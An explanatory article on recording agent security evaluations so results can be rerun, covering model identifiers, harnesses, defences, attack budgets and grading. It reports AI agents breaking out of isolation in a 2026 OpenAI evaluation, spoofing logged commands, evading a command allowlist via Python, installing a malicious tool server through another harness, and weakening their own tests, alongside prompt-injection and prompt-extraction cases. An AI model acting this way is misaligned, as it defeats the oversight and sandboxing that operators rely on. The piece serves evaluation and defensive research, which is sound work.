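# Reproducible security evaluations of AI agents: what to record so that results can be rerun and compared

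## What an agent security score depends on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. It can search a mailbox, edit a file or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step. A security evaluation puts the agent through a set of test situations and counts the outcomes. Reports usually give the result as a single percentage beside the model's name. But the model is only one part of what the evaluators ran, and a second team that knows only its name cannot rerun the same test or explain why its own result differs.

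Practices for what to record are still new. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

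### The parts of an agent

Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and a stranger sends the user a friendly message asking the reader to send a confirmation to an outside address. When the user requests a summary of recent mail, the assistant fetches the stranger's message with the rest, and the model carries out the request in it. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest based on this scenario, in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick a simulated assistant.

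The driving model is the language model that makes the agent's decisions during the run. In the contest it was either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. The harness consists of the prompts, tool definitions, memory, permissions and stopping rules around the model. The contest's harness included the instructions to the model, the code that placed retrieved emails in its input and the definition of an email-sending tool. The environment is the set of machines, operating system, containers, installed software, network and data in which the agent acts. In the contest it was mainly a mailbox of synthetic messages. The search component that selected relevant emails could belong to either the harness or the environment, and the choice matters little as long as the record describes the component.

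The contest also placed defences in front of the assistant, such as a classifier that screened incoming text for injections. When the classifier is on, the score measures the security of the assistant and classifier together. Evaluators therefore need to define the system under test, which is everything whose security the score is meant to measure, and state what it includes and excludes.

Publishers use different terms for the harness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls it a "scaffold". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that runs the tests, logs the steps and grades the results. "Harness" here always means the agent harness. Anthropic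 also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### Two kinds of benchmark

Benchmarks that measure resistance to attack usually report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, under a stated rule for what counts as each. On the 50 email cases in *LivePI* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, the rate ranged from 2% to 20% across five models. A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) drew over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

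Other benchmarks measure an agent's ability to do offensive or defensive security work, so a higher score means a more capable agent. SEC-bench, for example, gives agents software with known weaknesses and tests whether they can produce a working demonstration of the flaw or a patch for it. Anthropic outlines a smaller example in which the agent must repair a login that accepts an empty password. The graders run tests with empty and missing passwords and then check the security log.

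An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score for resisting attacks despite a poor score for capability, so a malfunction can look like good security. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents under controlled conditions, reports an attack success rate of 30.9% for an agent driven by the open model OSS-120B, about half the rate for some GPT models. The paper attributes this to the model's limited context, which it says made the model miss the injected text. To help distinguish security from malfunction, AgentDojo, a widely used test framework from ETH Zurich, also measures how often the agent completes the user's legitimate task. Shaw (2026) adopts this design in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*.

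### Six inputs and chance

For either kind of benchmark, one can write the score as

S = f(M, H, P, E, A, G) + ε

where M is the driving model, H the harness, P the access path, E the environment, A the set of attacks and tasks, G the grader and ε the effect of chance. The access path is the route from harness to model: a local server, the developer's own interface, a cloud reseller, a router or a proxy, with any filters on the way. The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a run counts as a success. Nobody can calculate f. The expression is a checklist, and the plus sign simplifies matters, since chance enters at many steps of a run.

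| Input | In the email example | In a static question-and-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3-medium | Present |
| Harness | Instructions, mail-sending tool, code that inserts emails | A prompt template at most |
| Access path | The service that runs the model, with any filters | Present |
| Environment | Mailbox and its contents | Absent |
| Attacks and tasks | Attackers' emails and the user's fixed request | Questions, but no attacker |
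| Grader | Rule on retrieval, detection and the tool call | Comparison with an answer key |
| Chance | Acts at every step and can compound | Acts once per answer |

Researchers divide the assembly in different ways. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses seven components, including separate ones for the computing budget and human help. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) derives six factors from the needs of particle physics, and they are close to the list above. The number of components matters less than Lin and colleagues' rule that two scores are directly comparable only when evaluators have controlled or explicitly analysed differences in the components.

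The effect of changing the harness can also depend on the model. In the indirect-injection tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 9.5% in its developer's harness and 12.5% in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several developers. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 66.2% in its developer's harness to 65.0% in OpenClaw. Differences this small may be partly chance, but they don't support using a fixed correction to compare results across harnesses. The choice of model clearly matters too, since the two models' rates differed by 52.5 percentage points in OpenClaw.

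Evidence on the access path is less specific to security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for instance because some providers limit the length of its input or store its weights at lower numerical precision. Agents also leave traces in the environment, so *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for wiping and refilling it before every trial. The paper also calls for checking the log of a mock mail server to see whether the model sent a message, rather than asking the model.

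Changing the attack set can reverse a conclusion about whether a model is secure. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, has an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks but 32% on the emails that Abdelnabi and colleagues collected. The harness and environment also changed, which may explain part of the gap.

The score also depends on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of coding tasks and found that the score from a single run through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They did not test security tasks, but the source of the variation is not specific to coding.

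### Four meanings of "rerun"

People use "rerun" for at least four different activities, and a record that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

A *re-grade* applies a grader to saved transcripts. It needs complete transcripts, including the arguments of every tool call, along with the relevant final state of the environment and the grading rule, but no access to the model. A re-grade can show whether the published figure follows from the recorded behaviour and how much it depends on the rule. Shaw's single-author preprint scored the same 258 attack runs under two rules. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success. It fell to 1.2% when the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal, because legitimate tasks often called for the same tool.

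Re-grading cannot fix a run that went wrong before it was graded. In the benchmark Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 injected texts never reached the agent, and only new runs could show what the agent would have done with them. The saved material must also be public. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model pipeline, does not publish its raw prompts and responses, so it claims only that others can check its analysis.

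A *repeat* runs the same configuration again, normally by the same team on the same equipment. All six inputs must still be available and unchanged. A repeat can show the spread that chance produces and failures that a single run would miss. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) had three models attempt each variant of a security task three times from one container image (a packaged copy of the software environment). Two of them earned full marks on all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o failed in different ways and at different points. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the model is hosted, a repeat may also become impossible later, because the provider may change the service. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording tool for agents, calls the same prompt sent a month later "a new experiment".

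In a *rebuild*, a different team assembles the configuration elsewhere from the record and the published files. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines "reproduced" similarly in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), as an independent group obtaining the same result with the original author's artefacts. Success shows that the record was sufficient and that the result did not depend on an unrecorded feature of the first laboratory. Failure is harder to interpret, because any of the inputs could have caused the difference.

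An evaluation is easiest to rebuild when the model is a local file. The package behind *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) gives the source and a cryptographic hash for each model file, so another team can confirm that it has the same one. It also provides a script that regenerates the analysis from saved runs and a separate command that runs the models again. However, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), which reviewed 22 studies with public artefacts, cautions that availability does not establish that the files are complete, that they run, or that anyone has independently reproduced the result.

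The last activity is a *retest*, which means testing the same claim after a component is no longer available, most often because a provider has withdrawn the agent's model. It requires a claim that makes sense without the missing component, plus whatever survives of the original set-up. ACM's term "replicated" is close, but it describes a team that develops its artefacts completely independently, whereas a retest reuses what it can. After their contest closed, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed collected attack emails against other models and found success rates of 58% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-5 mini. These results are good evidence that such emails work on models their writers hadn't targeted, but they can't be used to check the original figures for GPT-4o-mini.

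Reused material may also fit the new model badly. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) scores agents against recorded tool results, because scores from live services would depend on the day of the test. But any call without a close enough match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a new way to do the task fails.

### Why identical output is rarely the right target

Identical text and actions are a poor test of a successful rerun, because agents seldom reproduce them even when nobody has changed anything on purpose. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on regression testing for agents, lists the causes: model inference is not bitwise reproducible even at temperature zero (the setting meant to remove random choice of words), tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries alter how often a step runs. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026),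 the researchers reran an interrupted episode with the same model, prompts, decoding settings and random seeds, and the new output still differed from what they had already recorded. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs tend to diverge within the first few percent of their text and that the small differences then grow into different strategies.

A rerun can also print the same output as the original run but leave different stored state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 cases passed a comparison of printed output, database changes and test verdicts. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed. Most of the 26-case gap disappeared when they excluded printed output from the comparison, so much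 of the mismatch did not affect the result. However, they also found four discrepancies in stored state where the outputs and verdicts matched.

It is reasonable to require the deterministic parts of a record to match exactly. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for tool-using agents, feeds stored model outputs back through its system and accepts a replay only if every deterministic field matches. It reports new model calls separately, as a "non-deterministic replication". A workable standard for new calls is agreement within stated uncertainty, and ACM's definitions similarly require a result "with stated precision". If 3 of 50 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 6%, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 2% to 16%, treating the attacks as independent, so five successes in a rerun would not indicate a problem.

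### The attacker is part of the instrument

An agent's security score depends on how much effort goes into attacking it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent driven by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model, developing them on one portion of the user tasks and testing them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Raising the number of attempts at each of five malicious tasks from one to 25 also increased the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A record therefore needs to include the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, queries or amount of computation the attacker is allowed per target.

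A score also depends on which model the attacks were developed against. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while those that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Attacks collected against a weak model will therefore make a strong one look more secure than it is. The same problem arises with automated attackers. The security firm Gray Swan used one for the tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude.

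An evaluator who reuses the same attacks therefore keeps scores comparable but tests agents against increasingly outdated attacks. Updating the attacks gives a more realistic score that can no longer be compared with earlier ones. Defences change too. Between the two phases of their *LLMail-Inject* contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated the injection classifier, rewrote the instructions for the model that judged incoming mail, blocked close variants of first-phase attacks and dropped the two harder retrieval settings. The success rates of the two phases thus describe different systems facing different attackers, although both are *LLMail-Inject* results.

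## Describing the agent under test and its software

### Drawing the boundary

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a code repository, and a coding agent that reads them deletes a protected file in 12 of 60 runs. What the evaluator needs to record depends on whether they attribute this 20% rate to the model, to the model in that harness, or to the product that a company's developers use.

To make a claim about the model alone, the evaluator has to run it in several harnesses and show that the result does not depend on which one is used. A claim about the model and harness together needs only runs of that combination, provided the record identifies the version and settings of both. A claim about a deployed product also depends on who can start the agent, what content reaches it, which credentials it holds and what those credentials allow. For example, an attack that tries to make the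 agent delete a file will fail if the product has read-only access to the folder, whatever the model does, but could destroy far more than one file if the product holds an administrator's key.

A score measured at one system boundary cannot be assumed to hold at another. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for agents, reports attack success rates of no more than 1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo. On the paper's own benchmark, the rates for Anthropic's coding product Claude Code were between 21.7% and 26.7%. The attacks also differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the product's harness. Still, a model's low score on an older benchmark is weak evidence about a product's security.

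The difference can also be in the opposite direction. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test that OpenAI developed after its models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. The test measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up. The figure is the developer's own and comes from a single evaluation, but an effect close to that size would make a score meaningless unless the report also stated the boundary of the system tested.

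A boundary statement can be short. It might list the model, the harness at a given commit and the harness's built-in sandbox as the system under test, and note that they run under a test account that can write to one folder. It might then list the company's mail filter and access controls as outside the test. The container images and machines around the harness belong in the record of the environment.

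### Version, prompt, tools and memory

The harness record starts with a name and an exact version, preferably a commit, because a commit identifies one state of the source code. Many products update themselves, and a new release can change the default permissions or instructions, so a product name alone is not enough. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 169 coding tasks in which a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. A harness update of that size could change a capability score as much as a new model would.

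*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026), which used 23 tests to check whether off-the-shelf security controls work on coding agents, is a good example of how to record versions. It lists Claude Code 2.1.167 with Sonnet 4.6, Codex 0.139.0 with GPT-5.5 and the open-source harness Pi 0.80.2, and gives commit hashes for Pi, the sandboxing tool and two outside repositories of test material. Gore installed Claude Code through a package manager to prevent automatic updates, reset the agent's session between tests and restored the test server to a saved state after each one. However, some test prompts send the agent to the current version of a public repository instead of the pinned commit, so anyone repeating them would need to redirect the agent to a saved copy. The study's skill scanner was a vendor's online service, which users cannot pin to a version.

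The next item is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The evaluator's prompt file is often only part of it. TechTalks' *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum is a critical security blind spot* describes a Lasso Security study that ran an attacking agent in two harnesses with the same model, prompt, tools and targets. One harness, deepagents, added 7,041 characters of instructions after the researchers' prompt. The other, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, put a 148-character line before the prompt and placed most of its guidance in 28,595 characters of tool definitions. The two requests had similar total lengths, about 37,000 and 40,000 characters.

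Lasso ran five attacking models in two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK, for 1,000 attacks in all, and the average success rates were almost identical. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored nearly the same in both, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was better at extracting system prompts in one and at producing harmful content in the other. Lasso attributes such shifts to the position of the prompt, which is plausible, but the study swapped whole harnesses and so could not isolate the effect of position. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 22 successful attacks in deepagents and one in the Claude Agent SDK, because translation between two message formats ended its attacks in the SDK after an average of one turn. The format also affected filtering. On the same missions, a content filter stopped around 20 of GPT-5.4's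 attacks from deepagents and none from the Claude Agent SDK.

The record should contain the complete request the harness sends, including anything it adds on later turns. A hash alone is not enough, because nobody can recover the text from it. If a vendor will not publish its prompt, Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping the original where authorised reviewers can check it.

Tool schemas, the structured definitions of what each tool does and how the model can call it, also need to be recorded. Removing an email tool prevents attacks that depend on sending email, which improves the score without making the model more resistant. A schema can also contain the attack. In one task from a benchmark discussed below, the description of a documentation tool includes instructions to make an unauthorised administrator call. Because a tool's operator can change it after a user has vetted it, the record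 needs the text of every enabled schema, with its source and version.

An agent's memory at the start of a run includes saved notes, project instructions and anything the harness retains from earlier sessions. A note about a previous attack might make the agent more cautious, while a poisoned note could compromise a run that was meant to be clean. Evaluators can save a copy of the memory files or state that there were none. They should also record how the harness shortens long conversations, because a summary could drop the injected text or the user's warning against it.

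### Approvals, defences and plugins

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how security settings change a score. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot on 23 coding tasks, with misleading instructions or malicious resources planted in the working environment. All six harnesses ran on GLM-5.2. The researchers switched one security mechanism on or off while keeping the other settings fixed, and ran each combination ten times, for 2,500 trials in total. Code outside the agent's reach then checked files, databases and network records for signs of the attack and for completion of the user's task.

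| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve (skips confirmation) | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on outside tool servers | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
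| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| File path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Project trust (limits what a repository can load) | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Attack success here is the share of attack checks that came out positive. One trial can contribute several checks, so these rates are not directly comparable with a count of compromised runs.

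Approval settings had the largest effect, though its size varied by product. Turning on auto-approve raised attack success from 81.7% to 96.7% in Codex CLI and from zero to 90.0% in Qwen Code. With auto-approve off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, decided on permission requests, so the lower figures also depend on that model. An approval record should include the mode, the rules and their order of precedence, and the identity and instructions of the person or system that grants permission.

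The name of a setting is a poor guide to how well an active defence works. Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. In one Qwen Code trial, the list of allowed commands blocked a malicious checking program, but the agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. When Gore added one sandboxing tool to two products, the tool's network filter worked with Claude Code but conflicted with Codex's own network proxy, so Codex ran without the filter. A record of the intended configuration would have wrongly listed the filter as active, so evaluators should test that each defence is working before the run.

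Evaluators may be unable to establish which defences a closed product has, in which case the correct entry is "unknown". Zhu and colleagues rated ten defence mechanisms in 40 harnesses and could not settle 69 of the 130 entries for closed-source products, including whether any of the 13 products had an injection filter. Default settings also matter, because 109 of the 205 mechanisms Zhu and colleagues confirmed stay off until the user turns them on.

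Task scores help explain what a defence did. With project trust on, Gemini CLI did not start in any of its 40 trials, so no attacks succeeded and no tasks were completed. In the other four harnesses, attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4% with no loss of task performance. Network isolation blocked data theft but also downloads that the user's task required.

These results come from only one driving model, and each mechanism was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the table cannot rank the mechanisms against one another. With the injection filter, positive checks fell from 16 of 60 to 14, which could easily be chance. The paper also groups Claude Code with open-source harnesses, although the source code it analysed came from an unofficial mirror.

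The last part of this group is the list of installed plugins, skills (reusable instruction packages) and tool servers. An add-on can change the outcome even if the test does not target it. In one of Gore's runs, the agent found the security scanner among its skills and became suspicious of a request before opening the malicious document. It passed the test, but did not take that path again in similar tests. The list also has to include other agents on the same machine. In another test, Gore asked an agent in Pi to install a malicious tool server. Pi does not support tool servers, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there.

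### Limits and retries

A step limit, like a malfunction, can make an agent look more secure than it is, because the agent may stop before it reaches the malicious text. It can also make an attacking agent look less capable than it is. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which tests whether decoy servers can compromise agents that do security testing, states its stopping rule in full. A run ends when the agent declares the task complete, triggers the planted attack or reaches 70 turns. Anyone repeating the test can apply the same rule and separate agents that finished from those that ran out of turns.

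Token limits (caps on the amount of text the model reads and writes) are harder to compare across harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In Zhu and colleagues' usage data, with path restriction on and the same model and tasks, gptme averaged about 15 million input tokens per trial and Codex CLI about 1.7 million, including cached text. The same cap could therefore cut off most runs in one harness and none in another. Evaluators should record the limit and how many runs hit it.

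The harness may retry a failed call, and evaluators may repeat a failed run. Each retry can give an attack another chance. Timeouts can also change the result. Claude Code's documentation lists a default timeout of 120 seconds for shell commands and a maximum of 600, so a slow exploit might fail under one setting and succeed under the other. If evaluators discard crashed runs, they may also discard attacks that caused the crash. If they count every crash as a failed attack, a faulty harness gets a good security score. The record should state which errors lead to a retry, how many retries are allowed and how many took place.

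### A portable harness specification

Even evaluators who record all of this can produce documents that are hard to compare. Gertler and colleagues propose a common format that divides the harness into eight components: planning and orchestration, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime that handles timeouts and retries. They include a component if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost.

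They separate sandboxing from permissions because either can fail while the other works. A sandbox can confine a program correctly while the program destroys files inside its permitted folder, which is a permission failure. A strict approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox. A reader could not tell from a single "security layer" entry which weakness the system had.

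The required fields include the harness version, the model used in each role, the eight components and a list of what may change. Each run's record also includes the starting configuration, a log of important changes and the final state. The log gives the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it and whether anyone reversed it.

This matters most when an agent can edit its own harness. It might weaken a test, give a new tool write access and then turn off that tool's approval rule. Gertler and colleagues want the log kept where the agent cannot alter it, and checked against independent observations. They cite an outside investigation of the July 2026 OpenAI incident, which found that agents had shared ways to make recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale.

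The proposal's evidence that harnesses matter comes mostly from capability tests. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another, but with 50 tasks that is a difference of about five solutions, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. On CORE-Bench, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of hard tasks in a specialised harness and 6.7% in a general one. Vats and Golev found smaller differences in pass rates, which suggests that gaps of this size are not universal. However, evaluators cannot know in advance whether the harness will make a large difference, and recording the configuration takes little work compared with rerunning an evaluation.

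The format is untested. Gertler and colleagues based the components on coding agents and describe their use elsewhere as a hypothesis. In their worked example, compiled from Claude Code's documentation, they note that the product does not produce the three run-level records itself. An earlier template, HarnessCard, requires less because it describes the harness only once, at publication. That may be enough for a short test in which the agent cannot change its own settings, as long as the description covers the settings in force during the test.

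### Simplified systems and real deployments

A complete harness record can still describe a system that nobody deploys. For example, if an agent sorts issue reports in a public code repository, an injected instruction can cause harm only if an outsider can trigger the agent, the attacker's text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the agent's credentials and network access permit the harmful action. A benchmark that places the text directly in the model's input and supplies a powerful credential meets most of these conditions in advance, so it can make a weak attack look serious.

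Simplification can also hide attacks. A chat application that loads images automatically may leak private data through an image's web address, but a simulated application that displays only text would not reveal this. Gore's agent could install the malicious server in Claude Code only because Claude Code was on the test computer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their containers and simulated services do not fully reproduce real deployments.

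Testing a simplified system can be defended if the evaluator states what it includes and leaves out. Because Zhu and colleagues held the other settings fixed, they could link the list of allowed commands to the fall from 98.1% to 50.0%. That is difficult in a live product, where accounts, filters and content keep changing. This is a good defence of comparisons within the test, but a weaker one of the percentages themselves, which could be much higher or lower once the missing barriers and connections are present.

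Evaluators who want to draw conclusions about a deployment should state whether the test included, imitated or removed each barrier: limits on who can trigger the agent, what content it sees, what its credentials allow, and what its sandbox and network permit. They should also keep the failed attempts and note what stopped each one. An attack that failed because the model did not act on it may work after a model update, but one that failed because the agent lacked a credential will keep failing until someone grants that access.

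## Identifying the driving model

The record has to identify the exact model that drove the agent, and a name such as "GPT-4o" is rarely enough. Providers of hosted models distinguish between a snapshot, a dated or otherwise fixed version, and an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. Names are similarly ambiguous for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (weights) for download. One name can cover several revisions of the files and many compressed copies.

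### How often papers leave the model unclear

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in security research. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published at eight leading security and software engineering conferences between January 2023 and December 2024 for terms such as "LLM" and "GPT". They kept 72 of more than 1,000 candidates. Each of these papers depended on a language model for its main contribution, and either tested the security or safety of language models or used them for security work.

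Fifteen researchers then checked the papers for nine pitfalls. Two reviewers rated each paper independently and discussed any differences, and a larger group settled the 25 of 648 ratings still in dispute. Reviewers marked a pitfall "present" if it affected the whole paper, "partly present" if it affected only some of the method, and "likely present" if the evidence was indirect. Other labels covered pitfalls that were absent, inapplicable or impossible to judge from the text. Average agreement between reviewers was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the counts involve some judgement.

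The most common pitfall was model ambiguity (P9 in the paper's numbering), or giving too little detail to identify the exact model. It was present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine more, and none of the 62 discussed it. The pitfall counted as present if even one item was missing, such as the snapshot or the quantisation level, unless the version was clear anyway, so some of the 53 papers may have come close to identifying their models.

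The reviewers also found unjustified generalisation from one model to others (P8) in 34 papers (47.2%). For example, a paper might test an attack on a small Llama model and claim that it works on GPT models. They rated the pitfall as present in 14 papers, partly present in 19 and likely present in one. Vague claims counted as "partly present", so many of those 19 papers may contain loose wording rather than a false central claim.

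### What the missing details can change

Evertz and colleagues also tested how much the missing details matter. They rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose paper identified the model only as GPT-4, and ran it with three OpenAI models. With gpt-4-0613, the detector classified 88.7% of posts correctly and caught 82.1% of the hateful ones. With gpt-4-0125-preview, the figures were 77.2% and 41.0%, and with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 they were 82.5% and 61.5%. OpenAI sells these models as GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, so the experiment shows how much results can differ between models that a loose name could cover, but it provides little evidence about changes within one model line.

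The next experiment was closer to an agent security test. The researchers put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the response. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, using 16 types of attack. The attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 4.6% in one snapshot to 16.1% in the next. The rates for the two GPT-4 snapshots were 9.6% and 8.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A change of snapshot can therefore alter the attack success rate a great deal or hardly at all, and nobody can tell which if the paper omits the snapshot identifier.

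The same test on open-weight models varied the quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
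| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

If a paper omits the quantisation level, readers cannot apply a simple correction, because the effect varies between models. The 2-bit copies of CodeLlama leaked the key far more often than the unquantised model, while the 2-bit copy of Llama 2 from Ollama leaked it least of all, possibly because a badly degraded model cannot repeat the key. Even "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" is too vague, since the rate was 15.5% with one source and 58.2% with the other. The paper reporting these rates describes Ollama and TheBloke as inference engines, the software that runs a model, but TheBloke is a publisher of quantised files. The comparison does not separate the effect of the files from that of the software, so a record needs to identify both.

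### How the model behind a name changes

A provider can point an alias to a new snapshot without any change to the evaluator's code. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released the alias `chat-latest` on May 28, 2026, and moved it to new snapshots on June 24, August 6 and October 7. A result labelled "chat-latest, summer 2026" could therefore come from any of three snapshots. It can be hard to find out later when an alias changed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when `gpt-4o` had begun pointing to its August 2024 snapshot, and a reply listed current targets without dates.

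An undated model name can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot, and the record should state which. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the latest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers starting with the 4.6 generation.

A model's output can change even under a fixed identifier. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration behind an identifier constant, but says that changes to the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI has documented larger changes. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault that had degraded the models' understanding of images, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.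 An agent that works from screenshots could have scored differently before and after the fix, under the same model name.

Settings can change in the same way. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company unintentionally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. Open-weight repositories change too. Evertz and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k, which received a major update under its existing name. Microsoft published benchmark results for both versions and documented the commit, so a user who had recorded the commit could tell the versions apart.

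### Recording a hosted model

"GPT-5.6, default settings, temperature 0" is a poor entry. `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, the defaults can change, and the entry doesn't say when or through which service the test ran. A better one, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier requested | `gpt-5.6-sol`; provider listed no dated snapshot on the run date |
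| Identifier returned | `gpt-5.6-sol` in all 600 responses |
| Provider and interface | OpenAI, Responses API |
| Run dates | October 12, 09:10, to October 13, 2026, 17:45 UTC |
| Reasoning effort | High on every call |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and top-p not sent; no seed |
| Token cap | 16,000 output tokens per call; four calls reached it |
| Backend identifier | None returned |

The exact dates let a reader check the run against the provider's list of changes. Reasoning effort controls how much work the model does before it answers. If the harness varies it, evaluators should record the value for every call. The token cap in this entry applies to each response and is separate from any limit the harness sets on the whole run.

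Sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p (which excludes the least likely options), control how the model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some providers no longer let users set them. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values for either, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the API version dated October 21, 2026 rejects both. For such models, the right entry is "not settable" and the API version.

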